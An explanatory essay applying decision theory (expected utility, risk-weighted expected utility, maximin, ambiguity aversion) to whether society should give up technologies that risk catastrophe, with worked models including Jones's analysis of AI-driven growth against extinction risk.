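# Does Risk Aversion Favor Giving Up Technologies That Could Cause Catastrophe?

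## What is being decided, and what risk aversion means

A few technologies could make human life far better but could also end it. A society able to build one of them can go ahead or give it up for good. Whether risk aversion favors giving it up depends on what "risk aversion" means, because the term covers several attitudes that do not all favor the same choice. The intuitive argument for giving it up is that a cautious society would decline to gamble the whole human future. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, offers ways to test that argument.

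The word "relinquishment" comes from a 2000 Wired essay on genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics by Bill Joy, a computer scientist and co-founder of Sun Microsystems. Joy considered leaving Earth and building defensive shields, thought neither would work, and concluded that the only realistic course was to limit "our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge." His model was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons, which take enormous effort to invent but which a rogue state or terrorist group could then easily copy. That example makes relinquishment look easy, since a country that gives up biological weapons gives up little that anyone wants. The decision is harder for a technology with vast benefits, and Joy saw that his three "do not divide clearly into commercial and military uses." He was also vague about how long the limits would last. Relinquishment in the strict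 sense is permanent, whereas a pause keeps the option of developing the technology later and regulation permits development under conditions.

If society develops the technology, things may go very well, humanity may go extinct, or there may be a long, miserable future with more suffering than good, which is worse than extinction. Discussions often leave out the miserable future. In the blog post *Choosing a future for humanity* (Cardiff University, 2021), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew pointed out that many of the technologies that might bring great happiness or early extinction might equally bring misery to many times more people than have ever lived. If society gives up the technology, it gets a more modest future, but that future has its own wars, pandemics and tyrannies, so giving up the technology is also a gamble.

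The standard way to compare gambles is expected utility. Give each possible outcome a number, its utility, for how good it is; multiply each number by the outcome's probability; add up the results; choose the option with the highest total. For a choice between developing and relinquishing, the rule yields a break-even probability, the chance of catastrophe at which the two options are equally good. Call the utility of the very good future G, that of the catastrophe C, and that of relinquishing M. The break-even probability is then

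(G − M) / (G − C).

Suppose extinction has utility 0, the modest future 1 and the very good future 10. Developing is then better as long as the chance of extinction is below 90 percent. If the catastrophe is instead a miserable future with utility −10, the threshold falls to 45 percent. If the catastrophe is extinction, but relinquishing also carries a 20 percent chance of it, then M, the expected utility of relinquishing, drops to 0.8 and the threshold for developing rises to 92 percent.

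Someone who finds 90 percent absurd can object to the numbers or to the rule. The first objection is that the very good future may not be ten times as good as the modest one. The second is that even if it is, a sensible person should not take a 90 percent chance of extinction to get it. People describe both objections as risk aversion.

### Diminishing returns

In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) define a person as risk averse with respect to some quantity if that person prefers a sure amount of it to a gamble that yields the same amount on average. Someone who would rather have $100 than an even chance of $50 or $150 is risk averse with respect to money. It matters which quantity is meant, because a person can be risk averse about one and indifferent to risk in another.

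Expected utility theory can explain why someone takes the $100. Each further dollar adds less utility than the one before, so the $50 they might lose matters more than the $50 they might gain. Economists call this diminishing returns, or curvature, after the bend in the graph of utility against money. Suppose someone starts with nothing, and their utility is the square root of the dollars they have. Then $49 gives them a utility of 7 and $100 gives them 10, so an even chance of $100 or nothing has an expected utility of only 5. They maximize expected utility by taking the $49.

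Much of the economic work on catastrophe uses a family of curves called CRRA utility, short for constant relative risk aversion. The utility of an amount c is c^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ), where the parameter γ (gamma) sets how fast returns diminish. At γ = 0, every unit adds the same utility. At γ = ½, the curve is the square root again, apart from a scale factor. At γ = 1, the formula breaks down and economists use the logarithm. Above 1, utility has a ceiling. With γ = 2, for example, utility is −1/c, so doubling wealth from 1 to 2 adds half a unit, and any further gain adds less than another half. A person with that curve will refuse to risk much for more wealth, however large the gain.

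A concave utility function makes an expected-utility maximizer cautious about money, consumption, or years of life, but not about utility itself. Once each outcome has been assigned a utility, the maximizer chooses the gamble with the higher average utility, however small the difference.

### Extra weight on worse outcomes

In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) gives an example to show why that might be wrong. A birdwatcher named Sheila cares only about pleasure, and she gets the same amount from every new species she sees. The blue tit in her grandparents' garden added as much to her life as the golden eagle that was her two hundredth. She is choosing between two birthday trips. At Shapwick Heath she is sure to see 49 new species. At Leighton Moss she will see 100 if the migration has not started and none if it has, and she thinks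 the chances are even.

With one unit of utility per species, Leighton Moss has an expected utility of 50 and Shapwick Heath has 49, so she would maximize expected utility by going to Leighton Moss. Pettigrew thinks it would be quite rational for her to go to Shapwick Heath, where she is sure to see some species. Diminishing returns can't be the reason, because each species adds the same utility.

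One could object to the example that utilities are only numbers summarizing what a person prefers, so Sheila's choice of Shapwick Heath would show that each extra bird adds less to her utility after all. Pettigrew therefore needs utility to measure something independent of choices between gambles. In Sheila's case this is her pleasure, and in the moral cases it is how good a whole future would be.

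The best-known theory that lets Sheila stay safe is risk-weighted expected utility, or REU, which the philosopher Lara Buchak set out in her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, states the rule in a convenient form. List the possible outcomes from worst to best, with utilities u₁, u₂ and so on up to uₙ, and let p₂ be the probability of getting an outcome at least as good as the second, p₃ the probability of getting one at least as good as the third, and so on. Then

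REU = u₁ + r(p₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁).

The calculation starts with the worst outcome, since the chooser is guaranteed at least that, and adds each possible improvement on it. Expected utility multiplies each improvement by the probability of getting it. REU first passes that probability through the risk function r, which turns 0 into 0 and 1 into 1 and never decreases. If r leaves every probability unchanged, REU is the same as expected utility. If r(x) = x^k with k above 1, uncertain improvements get less weight than their probabilities, so worse outcomes count for more and the chooser is risk averse. Sheila still believes the chance is one half, so she isn't mistaken about the odds; r describes how much weight she gives the better half of the possibilities.

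Shapwick Heath gives her 49 whatever happens, so there is no improvement to discount and its REU is 49. Leighton Moss gives her 0 at worst, with probability ½ of an improvement of 100, so its REU is r(½) × 100. She therefore prefers Shapwick Heath when r(½) is less than 0.49. If r(x) = x^k, this is true when k is greater than about 1.03.

That threshold is tiny because Pettigrew set the two trips only one bird apart on average, so it doesn't indicate how cautious real people are. An earlier version in his blog post had a wider gap. It offered 10 species for certain or a 60 percent chance of 20, and he thought many people would still take the 10. That gamble averages 12 species, so someone would choose the safe trip only if their k were above about 1.36. The table shows the certain number of species that Sheila would accept in place of various chances of seeing 100.

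| Value of k | 80% chance of 100 | 50% chance of 100 | 10% chance of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (expected utility) | 80 | 50 | 10 |
| 1.03 | 79.5 | 49 | 9.3 |
| 1.5 | 71.6 | 35.4 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 64 | 25 | 1 |

Pettigrew calls a k just above 1.5 moderate, but it cuts the value of the 10 percent chance by more than two thirds and that of the 80 percent chance by only about a tenth. Under a risk-averse r, small chances of very good outcomes lose the most value, and the case for a dangerous technology sometimes rests on such a chance.

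### The Allais choices

Sheila is hypothetical, and someone might deny that her choice is reasonable. Older evidence against expected utility comes from a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Mogensen presents them as a lottery in which one of 100 numbered tickets is drawn at random.

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
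| Gamble B | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Gamble C | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| Gamble D | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |

People tend to prefer B to A and C to D. Each preference makes sense on its own. B guarantees a million dollars, and choosing A means giving up that guarantee. C and D will both probably pay nothing, so people may as well choose the larger prize.

No utility function allows both preferences. A and B pay the same on tickets 1 to 89, so under expected utility those tickets cancel out, and preferring B means valuing an 11 percent chance of $1 million more than a 10 percent chance of $5 million plus a 1 percent chance of nothing. C and D also pay the same as each other on tickets 1 to 89, so preferring C means the reverse. The contradiction holds however steeply the value of money diminishes.

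REU allows both preferences. Let $0 have utility 0, $1 million have utility 1 and $5 million have utility 2, and let r(x) = x². B is worth 1. A is worth 0.99² for the 99% chance of at least $1 million, plus 0.10² for the 10% chance of a further unit of utility. That totals 0.9901, so B is preferred to A. C is worth 0.10² × 2, or 0.02, and D is worth 0.11², or 0.0121, so C is preferred to D.

Buchak argues that expected utility leaves out the shape of the gamble as a whole. Under expected utility, a given chance at a prize adds the same amount to a gamble whatever else the gamble contains. Under her alternative, to use an example from a review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a 20 percent chance of a million dollars may count for more than twice as much as a 10 percent chance. With r(x) = x², it counts for four times as much.

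One defense of expected utility, which Mogensen cites, goes back to Howard Raiffa in 1968. Someone who chooses A and draws ticket 100 gets nothing and also regrets giving up a sure million. If that regret counts as part of the outcome, the contradiction disappears. So the Allais choices do not refute expected utility, but they do show that the curvature of utility in money cannot fully explain how people treat risk.

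### Caution about resources and caution about value

Curvature and REU are easy to confuse because they can produce identical behavior. Suppose two people start with nothing. One has square-root utility for money and maximizes expected utility. The other values every dollar equally and follows REU with r(x) = x². Both value an even chance of $100 at $25 in cash, and they also agree on the value of any other chance of $100.

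If each of them first receives $100 to keep, the person with square-root utility now values the same gamble at about $46, because being richer makes that person less risk-averse. The REU follower still values it at $25.

The two accounts differ more when the prize is not money. Suppose the gamble is over happy lives, and each extra happy life makes the world better by the same amount, as total utilitarians hold. The square-root curve described how money benefits one person, so it gives no reason for caution about the number of happy lives. REU's reason for caution still applies. Pettigrew made this explicit in the 2024 version of the paper in *The Monist*, which replaces the bird example with one in which Sheila is a donor who can either ensure that 49 more happy people will exist or take an even chance of 100 or none.

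Diminishing returns are a reason for caution about resources, and the strength of that reason depends on what the resources do for people. If a technology would mainly make comfortable people richer, diminishing returns may make that benefit almost negligible compared with the chance of losing everything. If it would mainly add a vast number of good lives, diminishing returns to wealth do not reduce that benefit. REU allows caution about value itself, so it applies in both cases, though it also gives heavy weight to any miserable future, including one that might follow relinquishment. A person can accept both kinds of caution, but an argument for one does not establish the other, and much of the disagreement over relinquishment comes from confusing the two.

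### Maximin, difference-making and ambiguity

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Under maximin, Sheila should go to Shapwick Heath, even if it offered a single new species and Leighton Moss offered a 99 percent chance of a hundred. REU approaches maximin as k grows, because r then shrinks every probability short of certainty toward zero, so that only the worst outcome affects an option's value. Since maximin doesn't take into account how likely the worst outcome is, its verdict on a technology depends entirely on which disasters one counts as possible. If extinction is the worst possible outcome of both options, maximin ranks them equally.

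Difference-making risk aversion is instead an aversion to risk in how much difference one's own actions make. Greaves and colleagues describe a donor, Evie, with $1,000 to give away. She believes that preventing human extinction would do the most good on average, but her gift has perhaps one chance in a trillion trillion of saving humanity. A health charity would very probably do a modest amount of good. Many people in her position choose the charity and call the choice risk averse, but it is risk averse only about the difference the donor makes. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organization, Hilary Greaves noted that this is not what people normally mean by the term. Someone averse to bad states of the world might well spend more on preventing extinction, although Greaves and colleagues say such aversion can favor spending either more or less.

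The distinction applies to a ban on a dangerous technology. Someone who strongly wants to avoid having no effect may decide not to campaign for the ban, since one more campaigner will almost certainly not change the result, even if they think the world would be much safer without the technology. This attitude is harder to apply to a whole society, because the difference an action makes depends on what it is compared with, usually doing nothing. If doing nothing means leaving the technology unbuilt, then giving it up is certain to make no difference, and developing it is the gamble. But where development is already under way, doing nothing may mean letting it continue, and then the ban is the intervention that might backfire.

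Ambiguity aversion is extra caution about options whose probabilities are unknown. Greaves and colleagues illustrate it with two urns, following an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black. The other holds 100 balls in an unknown mix of the two colors. Many people offered $100 for drawing a given color prefer to draw from the first urn, whichever color wins. This preference is hard to reconcile with expected utility theory, because red and black would both need a probability below one half in the second urn.

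One common model of the attitude uses a range of probabilities instead of a single figure. It calculates the expected utility at each end of the range and gives more weight to the lower one. If the chance of winning from the unknown urn is between 40 and 60 percent, and each dollar adds the same utility, the bet is worth between $40 and $60. Someone who puts three quarters of the weight on the lower figure values the bet at $45, and so prefers the known urn, which is worth $50.

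The chances of catastrophe from a new technology look much more like the second urn. In his *Wired* essay, Joy quoted the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through." Neither estimate is based on anything comparable to counting the balls in an urn. An ambiguity-averse society would count that uncertainty against developing the technology, but it would also have to count uncertainty against relinquishing it, because the odds for the centuries after a permanent ban are no better known.

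## How risk aversion changes the highest acceptable chance of catastrophe

We can use a small model to calculate how far each kind of risk aversion lowers the break-even probability. Its numbers are illustrative and are not estimates for a real technology. If a society develops the technology and succeeds, its future has a value of V. If development ends in extinction, the value is 0. If the society relinquishes the technology, it gets a guaranteed share of V, called b. For example, when b is 0.5, relinquishing the technology gives the society half the value of success.

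Let p be the probability that development ends in extinction. Under expected utility, the general formula for the break-even probability, (G − M) / (G − C), becomes (V − bV) / V, or

1 − b.

Under REU, success gets a weight of r(1 − p). If r(x) = x^k, developing is worth (1 − p)^k × V, and the break-even probability is

1 − b^(1/k).

With b = 0.5, the highest acceptable chance of extinction falls from 50 percent under expected utility to about 29 percent at k = 2. The table gives this limit for other values.

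| Share b that relinquishing secures | k = 1 (expected utility) | k = 1.5 | k = 2 | k = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | 6.8% | 5.1% | 4.1% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 37.0% | 29.3% | 24.2% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 78.5% | 68.4% | 60.2% |
| 0.001 | 99.9% | 99.0% | 96.8% | 93.7% |
| One billionth | 99.9999999% | 99.9999% | 99.997% | 99.97% |

The last column is close to the most cautious attitude that Buchak considers reasonable. *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak 2019) suggests that a reasonable person could care about the worse half of the possibilities five times as much as the better half, but not much more. Mogensen translates this into r(½) = 1/6, or a k of about 2.6. Buchak calls the figure very speculative and thinks most people are far less cautious.

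### When extinction is the only danger

Risk aversion divides the acceptable risk by roughly k in the top row of the table but hardly changes it in the bottom row. For example, suppose development has a 99.99 percent chance of ending in extinction. At k = 2, the remaining one chance in 10,000 gets a weight of only one in 100 million. But success is a billion times as good as relinquishing, so developing is still ten times as good overall.

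Giving extinction extra weight does little to support a ban here because relinquishing the technology is better than extinction by only a billionth of V. k would have to be about 30 to bring the break-even probability down to 50 percent. At that level of risk aversion, the birdwatcher Sheila would rather see five species for certain than take a 90 percent chance of seeing a hundred.

Shares this small come from theories on which value grows in proportion to the resources that people put to good use. Forethought's essay *No Easy Eutopia* estimates that a civilization starting from Earth could affect 20 billion galaxies. On such a theory, an ideal society spread across the whole Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future. But giving up a technology might not confine humanity to one galaxy. If people could reach most of the same future more slowly by other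 means, b would be far larger.

Forethought concedes that such theories can look fanatical. Its example is a choice between a very good society that never leaves the solar system and a gamble with a 0.001 percent chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise. If value is proportional to resources, the gamble is vastly better, and a moderately risk-averse decision rule can't explain why taking it would be a mistake. Forethought puts the number of reachable stars at 10²², so if each star could support the same amount of value, the solar-system society has a b of about 10⁻²². At k = 2, the gamble is worth about 10⁻¹⁰ of V, which is still a trillion times as much as the safe society. Preferring the safe society requires a k above 4.4, well past Buchak's limit.

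So far the model has treated every future without extinction as a full success, which favors development. Forethought itself argues that most futures would fall far short of the best one, because a single serious moral mistake could lose most of the value. Suppose that a society which develops the technology and survives has only a one in ten chance of getting V, and otherwise ends up no better off than if it had relinquished. With b = 0.5, the acceptable chance of extinction falls to 9.1 percent under expected utility and to 0.5 percent at k = 2. Risk aversion cuts the threshold by a factor of 18 because most of the benefit depends on a small chance that REU discounts heavily. But with b at one billionth, the threshold at k = 2 is still about 99.97 percent, because V is so much larger than the value of relinquishing that it outweighs the discount.

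### When value has a ceiling

The result is very different if there is a limit to how good the future can be, because V cannot exceed that limit, however impressive the technology. If relinquishing the technology achieves 90 percent of the maximum, b is at least 0.9, and an expected-utility maximizer should accept at most a 10 percent chance of extinction.

Under CRRA utility with γ = 2, the utility of consumption c is 1 − 1/c, where c is measured in multiples of a bare subsistence level at which life is no better than extinction. Utility is 0 at subsistence and never reaches 1. A society that consumes ten times the subsistence level has a utility of 0.9. If a technology would double its consumption, utility would rise to 0.95, and the society should accept at most a 5.3 percent chance of extinction to get it. If the technology would multiply consumption by a million, the highest acceptable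 chance would rise only to 10 percent.

Logarithmic utility has no upper bound, and with the same starting point and millionfold gain, the break-even probability is about 86 percent. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) found a similar drop in acceptable risk using a model of economic growth from AI. The acceptable risk of extinction was one in three with logarithmic utility and 4 percent with γ = 2.

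One can also apply REU to a value with a ceiling. At k = 2, the highest acceptable chance of catastrophe then falls from 10 percent to 5.1 percent. Combining the two makes sense only if the ceiling describes how good the outcomes are. If someone inferred the ceiling from people's reluctance to gamble, using a k above 1 would count the same caution twice.

A ceiling on the value of a whole future is harder to believe in than a ceiling on what wealth can do for one person. Forethought points out that a ceiling on the total value of the universe would probably make no practical difference. The universe is so large, and may contain so many other civilizations, that humanity could change the total only slightly. Within that small range, each extra galaxy of good lives would add nearly as much value as the last. A ceiling makes b large only if it applies to the difference humanity makes and is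 low enough that a modest future comes close to it. Forethought thinks that views of this kind have serious problems, but they match the intuition that a flourishing solar system would be most of what anyone could want.

Someone unsure whether value has a ceiling could average the competing views. In one of Forethought's examples, the modest utopia is worth 0.0001 of the best feasible future on a view with no ceiling and 0.8 on each of two views with one. If the three views are equally likely, the average is about 0.53, so an expected-utility maximizer should accept up to a 47 percent chance of extinction to get the best feasible future instead. Forethought does not endorse this method, because it assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future is the same on all three views, which Forethought calls arbitrary. An astronomer using this method who learned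 in the 1920s that the reachable universe was a billion times larger than people had thought would have had to cut the weight of the no-ceiling view to less than a billionth of what it was. Under a method that gave that view more weight, the acceptable risk would be higher.

### When development could end in misery

Suppose that development can also lead to a miserable future with value −V and probability q, as well as to extinction with probability p. Pettigrew's model of whether to prevent extinction also gives good and miserable futures equal and opposite values, assuming that pain can be as bad as the greatest pleasure is good.

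The worst outcome of development is now −V. There is a probability of 1 − q of doing better than that, by an amount V, if humanity at least goes extinct. There is a probability of 1 − p − q of doing better by a further V, if development succeeds. The REU of developing is therefore

−V + r(1 − q)V + r(1 − p − q)V.

If b is close to 0, relinquishing is worth almost nothing on this scale, and development wins only if

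r(1 − q) + r(1 − p − q) > 1.

With a 20 percent chance of misery, a 20 percent chance of extinction and a 60 percent chance of success, the left side at k = 2 is 0.8² + 0.6² = 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, so the two choices tie. Under expected utility, development is better by 0.6V − 0.2V = 0.4V. The same degree of risk aversion that made almost no difference when extinction was the only danger cancels this large advantage when misery is also possible.

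This is because b measures how far relinquishing is from extinction, and extinction is no longer the worst outcome. Under REU, the break-even probability depends on where relinquishing falls between the worst and best outcomes. When extinction was the worst outcome and b was one billionth, relinquishing was at the very bottom of that range. With misery at −V, relinquishing is halfway up. If misery is the only danger, the break-even probability is the same as for extinction with b = 0.5, which is 50 percent under expected utility and 29.3 percent at k = 2.

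Extinction also matters more once misery is possible. The next table gives the highest acceptable chance of misery for several chances of extinction, with b close to 0.

| Chance of extinction | Acceptable chance of misery under expected utility | Acceptable chance of misery at k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 29.3% |
| 20% | 40% | 20% |
| 50% | 25% | 8.9% |
| 90% | 5% | 0.5% |

When b is close to 0, a 90 percent chance of extinction would not justify a ban by itself. But it leaves only a small chance of success to make up for the possible misery, and REU heavily discounts that chance.

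These figures depend heavily on how bad the miserable future is compared with V. If it is ten times as bad as success is good, the highest acceptable chance of misery, with no chance of extinction, is 9.1 percent under expected utility and 4.7 percent at k = 2. If it is a billionth as bad, the results are almost the same as without the miserable future, and no moderate level of risk aversion favors the ban. So someone who defends a ban by pointing to misery has to argue that the misery could be on roughly the same scale as the benefits of success. That is plausible for a technology that would let people settle other galaxies, because a cruel society could settle them too, but less plausible for one whose failures would stay on Earth.

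If the value of good outcomes has a ceiling and the badness of suffering has no matching limit, even a very small chance of catastrophe can be too high to accept. In one view that Forethought describes, the best feasible future is worth 1, a modest utopia 0.8, and the worst feasible future −10,000. Even under plain expected utility, a guaranteed modest utopia is then better than a gamble between the best and worst futures with a one in 50,000 chance of the worst.

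Without a ceiling, a moderately risk-averse society would still accept some large chances of misery. Forethought compares an ambitious option, with a 70 percent chance of the best future, a 20 percent chance of extinction and a 10 percent chance of dystopia, with a safer one. The safer option has a 90 percent chance of a modest utopia and a 5 percent chance each of extinction and the best future. Suppose value is proportional to resources, the best future is worth V and the dystopia is worth −V. Under expected utility, the ambitious option is worth 0.6V and the safer one about 0.05V. At k = 2, the ambitious option is worth 0.3V and the safer one about 0.003V. The safer option is better only when k is above about 3.4.

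The choice of bad outcomes can also determine the result of a more detailed model. *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, a report by the research organization Rethink Priorities, used REU to compare charitable projects. Its bad states of the world involved suffering hens, suffering shrimp, and the loss of the human future in an existential catastrophe. Projects to reduce existential risk were between five and about a hundred times as cost-effective as the next best projects if their effects lasted at least 10,000 years. This held under both expected value and REU, as long as the calculation left out ambiguity aversion. But none of the states was a long human future full of misery, so giving extra weight to the worst states could not count against human survival.

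### When the ban has dangers of its own

A ban might also lead to misery, though probably on a smaller scale, since people would have less power to spread it. Suppose the ban has an even chance of leading to misery worth −0.1V and otherwise leads to a modest future with b close to 0. Its expected utility is −0.05V. At k = 2, the better outcome gets a weight of only ¼, so the ban's REU is −0.1V + ¼ × 0.1V, or −0.075V.

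This breaks the earlier tie slightly in favor of development. With a 20 percent chance of extinction, the highest acceptable chance of misery from development rises from 20 percent to 22.7 percent. Even a 50 percent chance of misery lowers the ban's value only slightly when the misery is a tenth as large. If the ban instead carried a 20 percent chance of full-scale misery, its REU would be −0.36V. Development would then be clearly better, because the chance of misery would be the same either way and only development would offer a chance of success.

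In Buchak's climate example, too, both options carry a risk of catastrophe. If people may emit as much carbon as they like, there is a 5 percent chance of drastic warming, which is worth −10,000 to future people. Otherwise the outcome is worth 500. Strict limits cut the chance of drastic warming to 1 percent, but the good outcome is then worth 0. Expected utility favors free emissions, −25 against −100. At k = 2.5 the limits are better, about −248 against −764, and any k above about 1.2 favors them. Such slight risk aversion is enough because the possible loss is twenty times the possible gain. But if the gain rose from 500 to about 1,090, even someone with a k of 2.5 would accept free emissions.

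Maximin ranks Buchak's two policies equally because the worst outcome of each is −10,000, even though that outcome is five times as likely under one policy as under the other. In the ban model, if the ban guarantees bV, maximin rules out development even when the chance of extinction is one in a trillion and b is one billionth. If both choices could end in misery, but on a smaller scale under the ban, maximin favors the ban even if its misery is almost certain. But if extinction is the worst possible outcome of development, and the ban could lead to a miserable future of any size, maximin favors development even at a 99 percent chance of extinction.

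Buchak considers maximin unreasonable because it gives no weight to what might go well. Its defenders usually limit it to special circumstances. One proposal is to use it only when the non-disastrous outcomes differ in small or unimportant ways. That would rule out using maximin for any technology with vast benefits, where a society most needs advice. Buchak adds that anyone who applies maximin has to decide how unlikely a disaster must be before it no longer counts, because almost any policy, including a ban, has some remote chance of ending in misery.

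The last table compares the rules. Each figure is the highest acceptable chance of the catastrophe at the top of its column, assuming development can't cause any other catastrophe. The modest future under a ban is worth almost nothing compared with V if there is no ceiling, and 0.9V if there is one, in which case V is the ceiling. In the last column, the ban has a 50% chance of leading to misery worth −0.1V. This changes the figures most in the rows with a ceiling, because there the ban risks losing a future worth 0.9V.

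| Rule | Extinction | Misery worth −V | Misery worth −V, when the ban may also bring misery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, no ceiling | Almost 100% | 50% | 52.5% |
| REU with k = 2, no ceiling | Almost 100% | 29.3% | 32.0% |
| Expected utility, with a ceiling | 10% | 5% | 30% |
| REU with k = 2, with a ceiling | 5.1% | 2.5% | 24.2% |
| Maximin | None | None | None |

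## The case for relinquishing from diminishing returns to wealth

The main economic argument for relinquishing a dangerous technology is based on the low risk thresholds that follow when utility has a ceiling. As people get richer, extra income benefits them less, but they have more to lose by dying. A rich society should therefore accept less risk for further growth.

Jones, an economist at Stanford, applied this argument to AI in two models. In the first, society decides how long to run a dangerous AI before switching it off. In the second, it makes a single choice between adopting the AI and never adopting it.

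### How long to run a dangerous technology

Suppose AI makes consumption per person grow at rate g but has a chance δ of ending humanity in each year of use. Society uses AI for T years, a number it chooses, and then stops. To keep the algebra simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. With probability e^(−δT), everyone survives and consumes e^(gT) times today's amount forever. Otherwise, everyone dies and utility is 0.

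One more year of AI raises consumption by a fraction g, at a risk δ of losing everything. To compare the two, Jones expresses the value of a year of life in years of consumption:

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c).

The top of the fraction is the utility of living for a year at consumption c. The bottom is what a year's consumption would be worth if every dollar of it added as little utility as the last one. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as δ × v(c) is less than g, so society should stop when

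v(c) = g / δ.

American policymakers value a life at about $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that comes to $250,000 a year, or about six times average consumption. So v is about 6 today.

If AI brings 10 percent growth at a 1 percent annual risk, g/δ is 10, and society should run the AI until v has risen from 6 to 10. Under logarithmic utility, v rises so slowly that consumption must grow 55-fold before v reaches 10. That takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. At γ = 2, v equals 7c − 1, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's level, so v reaches 10 once consumption has grown by 57 percent. That takes 4.5 years, with a 4 percent chance of extinction. At γ = 3, it takes 2.4 years, with a 2 percent chance.

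Although curvature greatly affects when society should stop using the AI, it does not affect whether society should start. With 10 percent growth and a 2 percent annual risk, g/δ is 5, which is already below today's v of 6, so society should never switch the AI on, even under logarithmic utility. At that growth rate, society should start only if the annual risk is below about 1.7 percent. Jones made up the risk figures of 1 and 2 percent for illustration and thinks the real uncertainty about AI surely covers both.

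The answer also depends on how much the person choosing consumes. At γ = 2, someone who consumes half the American average has a v of 2.5 and should accept an annual risk of up to 4 percent for the same growth. Someone who consumes twice the average has a v of 13 and should accept less than 0.8 percent. A worldwide ban that suits rich countries could therefore leave poor ones worse off, at least if the growth would reach them.

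This model favors AI by assuming that growth stops completely when society stops using AI, although a society that gives up AI would presumably still grow. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds 2 percent annual growth without AI. With nearly logarithmic utility and a 1 percent annual risk, this change reduces the best length of time to use AI from 37 years to 15.

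### Whether to adopt the technology at all

Jones's second model is closer to a decision about whether to relinquish AI. Without AI, consumption grows at 2 percent a year forever. With AI, humanity faces a one-time risk of extinction at the start. Jones considers two cases if humanity survives: consumption grows at 10 percent a year, or a "singularity" makes it infinite at once. The table gives the highest acceptable chance of extinction. Its last two columns assume that AI also halves the death rate.

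| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the mortality | Infinite consumption, half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

At γ = 2, infinite consumption justifies at most a 7.1 percent risk of catastrophe. A year's utility in this model is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's, so an average American is at 6 now and infinite wealth would raise that only to 7. Ordinary growth would provide half of that gain in 35 years anyway, by doubling consumption and raising utility to 6.5.

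Jones values the whole future by discounting later years at 2 percent a year, after allowing for births and deaths. Living at the ceiling forever is then worth 350, ordinary growth 325, and 10 percent growth about 342. Relinquishing the AI leaves ordinary growth, which secures 93 percent of the value of living at the ceiling. The remaining 7 percent is the break-even probability.

Caring more about future generations strengthens this case for caution, as long as the AI only makes people richer. After 200 years of ordinary growth, utility is already 6.98 out of a maximum of 7, so the AI would improve the first century or two of a future that extinction would destroy completely. When Jones lowers the discount rate from 2 percent to 0.55 percent, the acceptable risk of extinction in exchange for infinite consumption falls to 3.1 percent at γ = 2 and 0.9 percent at γ = 3. The acceptable risk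 approaches zero as the discount rate does.

This argument depends on the value of wealth having a ceiling, which requires γ above 1. At γ = 1 or below, any risk short of certain extinction is acceptable in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones finds that result unappealing and points out that economists mostly work with values above 1. But their estimates come from how people work, save and invest, and nobody has observed a person a million times richer than today's average. And rejecting a low γ because it permits reckless gambles builds an aversion to gambling with extinction into the measure of what wealth is worth, so the measure can't provide independent support for that aversion.

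### Whether new goods raise the ceiling

The economist Philip Trammell has a more specific objection to extrapolating from today's consumers. In the talk *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Trammell imagines a society whose only consumer good is horses. Its economists would find that utility approaches a ceiling as people get more horses. Yet a middle-class American today seems better off than a middle-class member of that society could be with any number of horses. The ceiling existed because people had only horses to consume, and new kinds of goods raised it.

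In Trammell's model, people spread their spending over a range of goods, with diminishing returns to each. The ceiling on utility is then proportional to the number of goods, but only goods that do something new count, so a double-sized loaf of bread doesn't raise it. Welfare per person can grow without limit if the range of goods does, even when γ is well above 1 for the goods available at any one time.

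This could change Jones's results a great deal. If a successful AI doubled the ceiling at once and relinquishing AI left it unchanged, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption at γ = 2 would rise from 7.1 percent to about 54 percent. But a society without AI would also keep inventing things, so the ceiling would rise under both choices. The effect depends on how many valuable kinds of goods only the dangerous technology could provide, and Trammell doesn't establish how many there are. Trammell also finds it very plausible that people today are not far from the ceiling that existing goods impose.

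### Longer lives

Jones's exception doesn't require changing the ceiling. An AI that could speed up growth so much might also cure cancer and heart disease. If it cut the annual death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, life expectancy would rise from 100 years to 200. With 10 percent growth, the acceptable risk of extinction would then rise from 4.9 to 29 percent at γ = 2, and from 1.9 to 26.5 percent at γ = 3.

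Jones explains that lower mortality is "in the same units" as existential risk. Someone whose utility is close to its ceiling gains very little from more money this year but gains a full year's utility from another year of life. Growth hardly matters to the result. At γ = 2, an AI that halved mortality but did not raise growth would still justify an existential risk of about 26 percent. Halving mortality lowers the overall discount rate from 2 percent to 1.5 percent, which raises the total value of the same annual utility by a third. With that increase, a risk of up to a quarter leaves the expected total at least as high as before.

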